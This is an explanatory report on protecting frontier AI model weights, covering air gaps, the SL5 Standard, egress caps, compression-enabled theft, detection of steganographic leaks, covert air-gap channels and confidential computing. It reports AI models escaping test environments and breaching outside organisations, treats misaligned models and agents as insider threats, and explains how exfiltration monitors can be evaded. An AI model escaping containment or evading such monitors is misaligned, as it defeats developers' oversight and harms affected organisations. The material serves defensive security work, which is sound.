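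A sandbox is a restricted environment for running unvetted code. Developers use sandboxes to test AI models, which often need extra software packages, so some sandboxes may fetch packages through a proxy, which is also a filtered connection. The proxy software can have flaws, and every request sends some information out. The developer can avoid these risks by copying approved packages to a server inside the sandbox's network and removing the proxy.

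Management networks are easy to overlook. Even if the accelerators have no route to the internet, administrators may control the servers' BMCs from office laptops on which they also read email. An attacker who infects one of these laptops can reach the BMCs and, through them, the servers. The cluster is then at best a separate segment rather than fully isolated. The separate management zone that Guo and Tomlinson describe only helps if the office network can't reach it freely.

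Some authors use "air-gapped" for systems that still receive data. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes an "air-gapped" terminal that runs an AI model locally and receives data by broadcast or through a data diode. The terminal can't send a user's prompts to any outside network, which helps protect privacy. But it has a one-way link rather than an air gap, and anyone who can tamper with the broadcast can send it malicious data.

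### The network design in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard (March 2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with engineers from AI companies, data centers and government. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips. The Task Force wants AI companies to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of activating SL5 within six months of deciding to.

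The outermost layer is an air gap around the whole SL5 network, where the developer builds, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. Data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software screens it there for poisoned or manipulative content, people review what the software flags, and only data that passes enters the network. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

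Weight enclaves lie inside the SL5 network and contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training, inference and fine-tuning. Everything else runs in the wider network. For example, if a model writes and runs its own research experiments, those run in confined environments outside the enclave. Researchers can therefore try out code that nobody has fully reviewed without running it on the machines that hold the weights.

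Only approved software may run in an enclave. Developers have to test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the accelerators check the signature before they run it. Nobody may write and test code interactively there. An attacker might still combine several approved operations in a way that leaks data. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest either firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order or larger units of code that developers have checked as a whole. They note that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such combinations.

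Each enclave must be in a single building and must not have a direct network connection to another enclave. If a transfer exceeds the enclave's egress limit, staff must carry it on encrypted physical media.

The wider SL5 network may connect several data centers and offices. Where a link enters or leaves a site, the developer installs at least two encryptors in a row, which encrypt everything leaving the site and decrypt everything arriving. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker who can break only one of them still gets unreadable data. The standard requires the devices to come from different manufacturers, which makes them less likely to have the same flaw, but two manufacturers may still use the same chip or software library.

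The physical rules support the network design. Everything connected to the SL5 network must be in specially built rooms without wireless devices, and at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside. Enclave servers that process the most sensitive models go into shielded racks that reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

Parts of this design don't fit the usual meaning of "air gap". The standard calls weight enclaves air-gapped, but it allows code and requests to pass through a filtered connection between an enclave and the wider SL5 network, which is air-gapped. That network's air gap depends on encryption wherever a link between sites runs through places the developer doesn't control. Thiergart and colleagues consider it an open question whether any number of encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state.

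No version 0.2 of the standard appears to have been published. In a working copy of the standard's website, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the latest update as 4 June 2026 but still has the version number 0.1. The rule on enclaves is unchanged in the same copy's *Isolation of System Components* (SL5 Task Force).

### Does an air gap prevent remote compromise?

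The argument for an air gap has three premises:

1. The cluster has no connection to an outside network.
2. Nobody will add one.
3. A distant attacker can affect the cluster only through such a connection.

If all three are true, nobody can compromise the cluster remotely. Calling the cluster safe also assumes that remote attacks are the main danger.

The first premise is hard to verify in a building with thousands of cables and devices. Many secret government networks run automatic tests that try to send data to the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. This is one person's figure and the events may have been minor, but the operators of these networks take isolation very seriously.

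In 2026, AI developers also discovered that models could reach the internet from some test environments that were meant to be closed. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test reached the internet through a flaw in third-party software and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. At Meta, a misconfiguration gave a model internet access during a test.

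A model can't reach an outside network without a physical connection, so each of these environments must have had one. The incidents are therefore evidence against relying on software settings for isolation, not against air gaps. They also show that the danger can come from inside. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as an insider threat. Many of their measures against spies would also hinder such a model, but version 0.1 contains none designed specifically for it.

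The second premise depends on people, and an attacker can put pressure on them. RAND describes how an attacker might disrupt an important service so that staff, hurrying to repair it, connect a debugging device to the isolated system. Staff can also face pressure without an attacker, such as when a supplier asks for remote access to maintain a cooling system or a manager wants to check on a training run from home. An operator can refuse these requests, but has to keep doing so for years.

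The third premise is false as it stands. Attackers have repeatedly crossed air gaps with infected storage devices, and they can tamper with hardware or software before the operator installs it. Malicious code that arrives by either route can corrupt a model or delete checkpoints without contacting its author. An air gap makes theft much harder, though, because the code also has to get the weights out of the cluster.

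Researchers have found ways to send data across an air gap. Malware can transmit ultrasound through a computer's internal speakers or use an internal data cable as a radio transmitter. These channels are slow: at an assumed 10 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take 26 seconds to transmit, and two terabytes of weights would take about 50,000 years. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak full weights this way, but warns that an attacker could steal a key and use it to decrypt weights obtained by another route. The shielded racks in the SL5 Standard are meant to block such signals.

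Remote attacks are probably the main danger for an ordinary company. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported data breaches in the United States, almost 12 percent of which involved a physical element. But these figures mostly describe connected organisations. If a company isolates its cluster, a determined attacker will turn to the building, the suppliers and the staff. RAND mentions attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed devices that recorded keystrokes.

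Insiders can also take things much smaller than a model. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 confidential documents on chip design. She pointed out that an important algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code. An air gap cannot stop an employee from memorising them.

### What isolation costs

A company that sells access to a model has to connect it to customers. The SL5 Standard avoids this problem by covering only internal use. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer that has nearly automated AI research to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. But if the company also sells that model, it needs another copy on connected servers, which a thief would try to steal instead, so the air gap protects the model's weights only until the company releases it to the public.

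In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could offer inference at all at SL5. RAND gave a partial answer in August 2026 with its design for highly secure inference data centers. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes. The rules for moving data between the parts are formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to behave as specified. RAND says operators could build such a facility today with proven technology. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use.

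Comer and Young (2026) describe similar compromises in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Using a method from safety engineering, they started with the losses to avoid and then removed every step and feature that the facility doesn't need. The resulting data center has fixed software, no networking, custom-built equipment and very few people on site. Its service is intermittent and delayed, which could be acceptable to an intelligence agency analysing documents overnight but not to a company running a public chatbot.

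Customers sometimes want isolation to protect their own data. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI systems because of concerns about the security and privacy of data that users send to cloud models. The thefts of prompts in autumn 2026 support that concern. But a customer who runs a model behind its own air gap needs a copy of the weights, so the developer of a closed model has to trust the customer's security as well as its own.

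Training across several sites is hard to reconcile with isolation. Developers spread training over data centers partly because a single location may not have enough electricity. The sites then have to combine their updates to the weights regularly. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each update takes two bytes per weight, and a training step takes ten seconds. Each site would have to send two terabytes every ten seconds. A 400-gigabit-per-second link would need 40 seconds to send that much, so the accelerators would spend most of their time waiting. Compressing the updates or exchanging them less often reduces the problem.

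The SL5 Standard rules out even the fast link, because it prohibits direct connections between enclaves at different sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative alternative, in which each site does reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and couriers exchange the corrections once a day on physical media. If each step took ten seconds, a site would train for 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model could drift far apart. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules, and they invite other solutions.

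Isolation also slows down everyday work. Researchers can't try a quick change on a model in an enclave, and patches take longer to arrive. Thiergart considers it unrealistic for developers to move all their engineers next to the data center. The standard permits remote offices instead, but they have to meet the same strict building rules.

### Isolation or zero trust

Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". Thiergart similarly argues that every additional component gives attackers another opportunity, so reaching SL5 requires radically simpler systems. Removing a physical connection is an effective simplification because the operator no longer has to rely on a firewall to secure it. A firewall must filter traffic correctly every time, and an attacker with a zero-day may get through anyway.

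The main alternative is zero trust, in which being on the internal network gives nobody any rights. The system checks the user's identity, the device's condition and the permission for each request, and grants only the access the task requires. The US National Security Agency recommends very detailed rules of this kind. Its *Network and Environment Pillar* tells organisations to start by defining their goals and listing all approved systems and sources of code.

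Among cloud companies, Google's security team is the best-known advocate of checking users and devices individually instead of relying on a protected perimeter. Google developed BeyondCorp to do this after intruders got into its network in 2009. Its engineers argued that a perimeter leaves a company exposed as soon as somebody gets past it, because the machines inside trust each other. Ray, for example, has no login by default, so if an infected storage device gets malicious code into an air-gapped cluster with unprotected Ray servers, that code can take over the rest of the cluster.

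The operator of a connected system can install patches as soon as they are available, receive warnings about new attacks and let outside specialists investigate an incident immediately. ETSI's requirements follow this connected approach. Help Net Security reports that the requirements restrict access to authorised users and systems, give each only the rights it needs, and require protection for data sent to and from the platform.

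Zero trust relies on software to check requests, which is its weakness. The identity service, the devices and the programs that enforce the rules can all have flaws, and quick patching doesn't help against zero-days. Valid access can also end up with the wrong people. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported incident at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the restricted model Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. They were able to use the model, which is different from stealing its weights.

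Operators can combine the two approaches. The SL5 Standard specifies an air gap around the cluster, but inside it accelerators must also authenticate each other before exchanging data, and enclaves block unapproved software. The contributors it thanks include former security leaders from Google and Google Cloud, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The main disagreement is about whether the most valuable models should have any outside connection. A model in public use needs one, and zero trust is the better basis for protecting it. The argument for an air gap is much stronger for an unreleased model that could automate AI research, because the developer doesn't have to serve it to customers and the likely attackers include states with a supply of zero-days.

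### Can a private company keep out a state?

People working towards SL5 say that current practice is far short of it. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers had almost completed SL2 and were moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3 in 2026. Both are outside estimates, since companies don't publish their security level. IAPS finds that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that AI research will be automated before anyone reaches SL5 unless there is a change of course.

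A lower level, SL3, is much easier to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that a developer could introduce them within six to twelve months. But SL3 is not meant to stop intelligence agencies.

A company cannot meet some of SL5's requirements on its own. A government can investigate job applicants using records and legal authority that a private employer doesn't have. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest approximation of this that is feasible for a private company, but leave open whether it is sufficient. They also let a company's security chief certify its buildings, but question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national sprint towards SL5. Government help would bring better vetting, intelligence about attackers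 and access to stronger encryptors, but a company would have to accept more state involvement in its work.

Sceptics, including some of the experts RAND interviewed, doubt that even this would be enough. Many people and machines have to use the weights every day, and a state needs to succeed only once in several years. Some would therefore put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft. Thiergart doesn't claim that SL5 would work indefinitely. She expects strong isolation to make attacks considerably more expensive and, if a model tries to escape, to allow time to find better solutions. That is a good reason to build it, but no one has shown that a developer can rely on the weights never leaking.

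## Limiting how fast weights could leave

Even a well-isolated cluster has to send some data out, if only answers for the company's own researchers. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave. Because a large model's weights take up terabytes and a page of text only a few kilobytes, the cap can let answers through and still be low enough that an intruder who controls every server behind it would need months or years to send out the whole model.

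In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 Redwood Research blog post, Ryan Greenblatt explained how to make the idea practical, though he thought the basic proposal was already well known. He gave it about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and about a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. These figures are guesses, and Greenblatt said he was not a security expert.

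In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are stricter protections for more capable models. The accompanying report lists egress bandwidth controls among the measures that protect weights against non-state attackers. Unusual bandwidth use can trigger a block on the suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that the first limits were not low enough to do this.

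The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, goes further by requiring hardware to enforce the cap on each weight enclave, so that the cap holds even if nobody detects a theft.

### The calculation

The minimum time for a theft is:

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ permitted rate in bits per second

An intruder could send out a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) in about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second, 185 days at one megabit per second, or 507 years at one kilobit per second.

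The cap has to apply to the total traffic leaving the zone, including traffic on the management network. If an operator instead limits each of 10,000 servers to one megabit per second, together they can send ten gigabits per second. If each server sends a different part of the model, the theft takes 27 minutes.

How slow a leak must be depends on the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react from leaks that take days or weeks, which a security team may be able to stop. If a leak takes years, the model may be outdated before the thief has all of it.

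A cap is also fairly simple to build. Greenblatt suggests a cable that physically can't carry more than the permitted rate, with splitters that feed several independent counters. The counters need no internet connection and could be made with different manufacturing processes, so a hidden flaw in one would be less likely to affect the others. They still wouldn't measure information that an intruder encodes in the timing of messages, so the operator has to limit that channel separately.

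### How far the weights can be compressed

Companies already compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief doesn't need a perfect copy and can accept a file that takes a lot of computing to unpack and repair. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested how much smaller the file can get under those conditions.

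The method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to the closest match in a codebook of typical groups. It then compresses the remaining errors the same way, in one to four rounds. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and briefly trains the model to repair the damage.

Brown and colleagues measured the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random weights scored 26 to 27 percent:

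| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost very little at 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenfold compression (Brown and colleagues round this up to sixteenfold). The larger model lost much more, but they used only 50 million tokens of text to repair it, compared with a billion for the smaller one. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, an existing compression method did about as well on the larger model. The new method was clearly better only at 1.5 bits, where both methods left the model badly damaged.

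Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B might remain usable after 160-fold compression, but they base this only on how close the compressed weights were to the originals. They didn't run full evaluations of the compressed model, so its abilities are unknown. They also found that larger models seemed easier to compress, which is a reason for caution because frontier models are larger still.

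Fourteenfold compression would shorten the 185-day transfer at one megabit per second to 13 days, and 160-fold compression would shorten it to 28 hours. The operator can offset this by lowering the cap by the same factor, as long as legitimate traffic still fits. Compression helps a thief less if the developer already stores the model in an 8-bit format.

Compression also makes a thief less likely to be caught before finishing. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who controls 200,000 accounts at a public text service and hides data in the answers. Each account receives ten pages a day, and a tenth of the bits carry stolen data. By their formula, a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights would take 6,000 days to steal, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from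 about 0.25 percent to 83 percent. If the daily chance of detection is 1 percent, the thief finishes the compressed theft only 15 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues call the detection rate highly situational, so these percentages are less reliable than the conclusion that compression helps the thief.

Brown and colleagues tried training a model to be harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3 to 10 percent more costly. They prefer a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. It could help trace a stolen model, though it can't stop the theft. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that is a weak test because the repair step in their own attack uses at least 50 million. They also did not test the watermark against deliberate removal.

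### When the outputs are not small

An egress limit works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. Thiergart and colleagues state this as a condition of their rule and require other controls where it doesn't hold. Inside an enclave, a developer can meet the condition by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, combining many results into one, or sending out only an experiment plan for weaker models to carry out.

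Limiting the rate is harder for a busy public service. Suppose it generates 100 billion tokens a day from a vocabulary of about 131,000, so that each token can carry 17 bits. Its output could then carry 1.7 trillion bits a day, enough for two terabytes of weights in a little over nine days. This is the worst case, because a thief who used all 17 bits of every token would be sending customers gibberish.

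The assumed volume is realistic. Greenblatt cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a cap just above normal traffic would delay a thief by one day. His calculation mistakenly equates a trillion tokens at two bytes each with 500 gigabytes instead of two terabytes. Correcting this gives four terabytes a day and a delay of six hours. A commenter on Rinberg's post puts both the daily output of a data center and the size of a model at one to ten terabytes. These are all outside guesses, but in each the daily output is similar in size to a model.

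A thief couldn't use the entire connection for long, because customers would notice they were getting no answers. However, operators have to set the cap above average traffic to handle busy periods, and a thief can use the spare capacity at other times.

Greenblatt proposes compressing the answers so that the operator can lower the cap. The strong model runs in an inner data center. A weaker model, whose theft the company could accept, runs in both the inner data center and an outer one, and predicts each token of the answer. The inner data center sends only the information needed to correct these predictions, and the outer one reconstructs the text and passes it to the customer. In a small experiment for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger got below one bit per token. At one bit, 100 billion tokens a day would fit into 12.5 gigabytes, and stealing two terabytes at that rate would take 160 days.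 Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits, but the experiment suggested that this would need further measures, such as training the strong model to give more predictable answers.

Rinberg and his co-authors compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size with a general model, and to 9 percent with versions adapted to particular subjects. They compressed mathematics and coding answers to about 3 percent by having the model rewrite them as briefly as possible. In their most extreme method, a small model attempts a problem, sends ten yes-or-no questions to the strong model and uses the replies to revise its answer. Only ten bits have to cross the boundary, but this closed 7 to 38 percent of the gap between the two models on harder tests. Rinberg says the method is not ready for production.

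### Checking outputs against a trusted copy

An intruder who wants to avoid notice can use steganography, hiding data in something that looks normal. For example, the intruder could make a compromised server write "big" to send a one and "large" to send a zero. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect this.

A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Another server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens. The verification system works in three steps:

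1. The gateway records each prompt, answer and seed in a log that an intruder can't alter unnoticed.
2. An isolated verification server selects answers at random and recomputes which tokens the model should have chosen.
3. The security team investigates if the differences are too large.

Checking takes less computation than generating the answer, because the verification server can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. But even servers that haven't been compromised can produce different tokens. Accelerators may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can decide between two tokens that were almost tied. In the researchers' tests, only about 2 percent of tokens could vary in this way. An intruder can hide data in the choice between these nearly tied tokens without being noticed.

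Rinberg and colleagues calculated that for Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, the tokens that pass the check could carry less than 0.5 percent of the information that unrestricted tokens could. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing the weights from the public service above would take about five years instead of nine days, or about 135 days if the thief also compressed the weights fourteenfold. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. At 100 billion tokens a day, the first rate would mean up to a billion false alarms daily and the second about ten million.

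The estimate also depends on the strong assumptions that the intruder cannot control the verification server, predict which answers it will check, or send data by another route, such as the timing of replies. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also protect.

A follow-up showed that the usefulness of these checks depends heavily on how they are turned into an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. The alarm missed every leak by an intruder who didn't know the seeds, and it went off for nearly all harmless traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended using their method this way and had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

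The new test combines evidence from whole answers. It gives more weight to a changed token if the expected one was much more likely than any alternative, because rounding rarely explains such a change. A suspicion score rises when these changes are more frequent than in trusted traffic and falls otherwise. The chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm stays below 1 percent, however long it runs, provided the prompts and servers remain similar to those used for calibration.

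This test caught every simulated leak by an intruder without the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seeds was harder to catch. The test detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model after about 85 answers, but on Qwen3-30B it missed leaks of up to 0.03 bits per token in all the simulated runs of 250 answers. If a leak at that rate went undetected in a system producing 100 billion tokens a day, two terabytes would take about 14 years to leak, or roughly one year with fourteenfold compression. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,400 tokens, or some thirty answers of the length in the test.

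### Leaks from air-gapped machines

An egress limit on a cable doesn't restrict signals that bypass the network. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many ways to send data from infected air-gapped computers. Four of them, called Fansmitter, Mosquito, AirHopper and RAMBO, show the range of speeds:

| Channel | Highest reported rate | 256-bit key | Two terabytes |
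|---|---|---|---|
| Fansmitter: noise from a cooling fan | 0.25 bits per second | 17 minutes | 2 million years |
| Mosquito: ultrasound between speakers | 166 bits per second | 1.5 seconds | 3,000 years |
| AirHopper: radio signals from a display cable | 480 bits per second | 0.5 seconds | 1,100 years |
| RAMBO: radio signals from memory chips | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 507 years |

These rates are for one computer with a receiver a few metres away. A thousand servers that each sent 1,000 bits per second could in theory send two terabytes in 185 days, but their signals would have to avoid interfering with each other, and someone would have to keep receivers near them the whole time. Noise and shielding in a data center would make this even harder.

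### What an egress limit does not protect

A cap on outgoing data only delays theft, and the delay is shorter for smaller files. At one megabit per second, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights could be stolen in 31 hours. Companies often adapt a public model with a small set of additional weights called an adapter. Rinberg estimates that with a cap of one gigabyte a day, a thief could steal a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours. Ten kilobytes of source code, which may be enough for a valuable algorithm, would take 80 seconds even at one kilobit per second.

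A cap on outgoing data also doesn't stop an intruder from altering or deleting the weights. Greenblatt points out that an intruder could run the model on the developer's own machines without the developer monitoring it. He considers this less serious than theft because the developer may eventually notice and stop it. Someone could also avoid the cap by carrying the weights out on a drive.

Encryption keys are the smallest target. Even at one kilobit per second, a 256-bit key gets out in about a quarter of a second, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

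## Encrypting weights in storage and in use

Encryption lets a developer guard a short key instead of terabytes of weights. This works well while the weights are on a disk or passing through a cable. Keeping the weights encrypted is much harder while a model is running, because the accelerator has to calculate with the decrypted weights.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as a checkpoint on a disk. Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines. Encryption in use would protect data while a processor is working on it.

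To load a model, a server fetches the encrypted file from storage over an encrypted connection, decrypts it and copies the weights into accelerator memory. Encryption at rest and in transit doesn't protect this copy, which stays readable until the model stops running, possibly weeks later. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could exploit this: the hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines), the operating system, another customer on the same hardware, or someone with physical access.

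*GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on a workstation GPU. The attacker must be able to run code on the same GPU as the target. The attack uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses memory so intensively that neighbouring bits change. The attacking program gained access to all of the GPU's memory and searched it for another program's secret keys. The keys were in memory for less than a millisecond, while copying all the memory took more than ten seconds, so the attacker first had to narrow down where they would appear. An attacker stealing a running model's weights would not face this timing problem, because the weights stay in memory far longer.

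Cryptographers can compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but their methods are far too slow for a large language model. The practical substitute is confidential computing, which keeps the weights readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware separates from the rest of the machine. The hardware encrypts the TEE's main memory with keys that the operating system and hypervisor cannot access, and detects tampering from outside. It also provides attestation, a signed statement of which firmware and software the TEE is running.

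Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide this protection for a virtual machine on the main processor (CPU). NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends it to GPUs and encrypts the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs. It is less clear whether it also encrypts the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does, but they leave that memory out of their list of what the system encrypts. Thiergart and colleagues count accelerator memory among the places where data is unencrypted during computation. If they are right, weights in GPU memory are safe only as long as the chip blocks outside access and nobody can physically tap the memory.

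### How the key reaches the weights

A developer can store the weights in encrypted form and make the key available only to machines that pass a check. The general procedure has six steps:

1. The accelerator boots from code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. This code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before loading it.
2. The chip measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes.
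3. The chip signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves it. The signed report also contains a random number from the key server, so nobody can reuse an old report, and a new public key.
4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the new public key and sends it. Only the protected area can decrypt it.
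6. The protected area decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA's current systems also involve the CPU. Asad and Grunseid explain that a verifier receives an Intel report about the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report about the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of NVIDIA's design, notes that the virtual machine typically holds all sensitive data before passing it to the GPU. The weights are therefore readable in the virtual machine before they travel to the GPU over an encrypted link.

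Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second on this link, compared with 51.6 without confidential computing. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes of weights onto an accelerator would take 29 seconds instead of two. Operators can usually accept this delay because the weights then stay in GPU memory.

The key server becomes a valuable target because anyone who can change its list of approved software can approve a program that copies the weights. If the server fails, machines that restart can't load the model. Attestation shows only which software started, not whether it has flaws. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved inference server, like those Wiz found in Triton, is already inside the protected area and may be able to read the weights.

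### Two-person approval

A single administrator who controls the keys could still decrypt and steal the weights. The SL5 Standard therefore requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations, especially those that involve the most valuable models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian from the group with the strictest vetting.

A login system can enforce this rule, but one of its administrators might be able to turn the rule off. Thiergart and colleagues also allow a cryptographic method in which nobody has the whole key. In a common version, the key is a number K, and the developer picks a random number a. Each custodian receives a different point on the line y = K + ax. Any two of these points determine the line, and K is the value of y at x = 0. A single point fits some line for every possible K, so one custodian alone learns nothing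 about the key. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders to make this exactly true. The custodians must combine their points inside protected hardware, because the machine that combines them reconstructs the key.

Two-person approval stops an insider acting alone, and an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. It doesn't stop two colluding employees, or an employee who persuades a busy colleague to approve a harmful request. NIST's general catalogue suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when safety requires an immediate response.

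Servers in a large cluster restart too often for two people to approve every key release. The key server can instead release keys automatically for routine restarts, while two people must approve exporting weights or changing the list of approved software. Guo and Tomlinson similarly recommend that a human give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. AI agents can also be insider threats, so a developer that lets them administer its systems should not accept one as the second approver, particularly if the first approver is an agent running on the same model.

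### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify their code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* likewise finds that the virtual machine has all the privileges needed to configure the GPU. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection can therefore endanger even a GPU that has no flaws of its own.

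The SL5 Standard requires an accelerator that can block the host's access to its memory, store its keys where the host can't reach them, and decrypt data only inside the accelerator. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows how to avoid relying on a trusted CPU. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether accelerators that meet all their requirements will be available in time.

Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, so manufacturers don't promise protection against someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. The SL5 Standard requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects tampering.

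Security experts consider these gaps important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank areas for work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

### What protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Their results vary from almost nothing to more than a third of the server's output:

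| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |

Part of the performance loss comes from encrypting the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In one test, the vLLM inference server sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so encryption added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling commands, which reduced the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times in an artificial test. The largest losses on a single GPU occurred because unmodified software made the GPU wait after each step while the new token travelled back to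 the CPU. A software patch lets the GPU keep working during that transfer.

The other performance loss comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which reduces the speed of their links by 10 to 18 percent. Better software can reduce the amount of traffic but can't restore the links' speed. The loss is larger in training because the GPUs communicate a lot. It is also larger for short answers, because the GPUs exchange much of their data while processing the prompt. In one eight-GPU test, the loss was 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens but only a few percent for answers of 2,048.

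If the training result held for a cluster of 20,000 accelerators, confidential computing would reduce output by as much as 2,000 to 2,600 of them produce. This extrapolation is rough because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers or the time needed for startup and attestation. They work for Confidential.ai, so a replication by researchers without a commercial interest would be valuable. They also assumed the system was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

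### Attacks on protected memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that an attacker places between a memory module and its slot. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that use one:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access; interposer for older DDR4 memory | Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, on servers |
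| Battering RAM | Physical access; cheap DDR4 interposer | The barrier around protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access; DDR5 interposer costing under $1,000 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through them, NVIDIA's GPU attestation |

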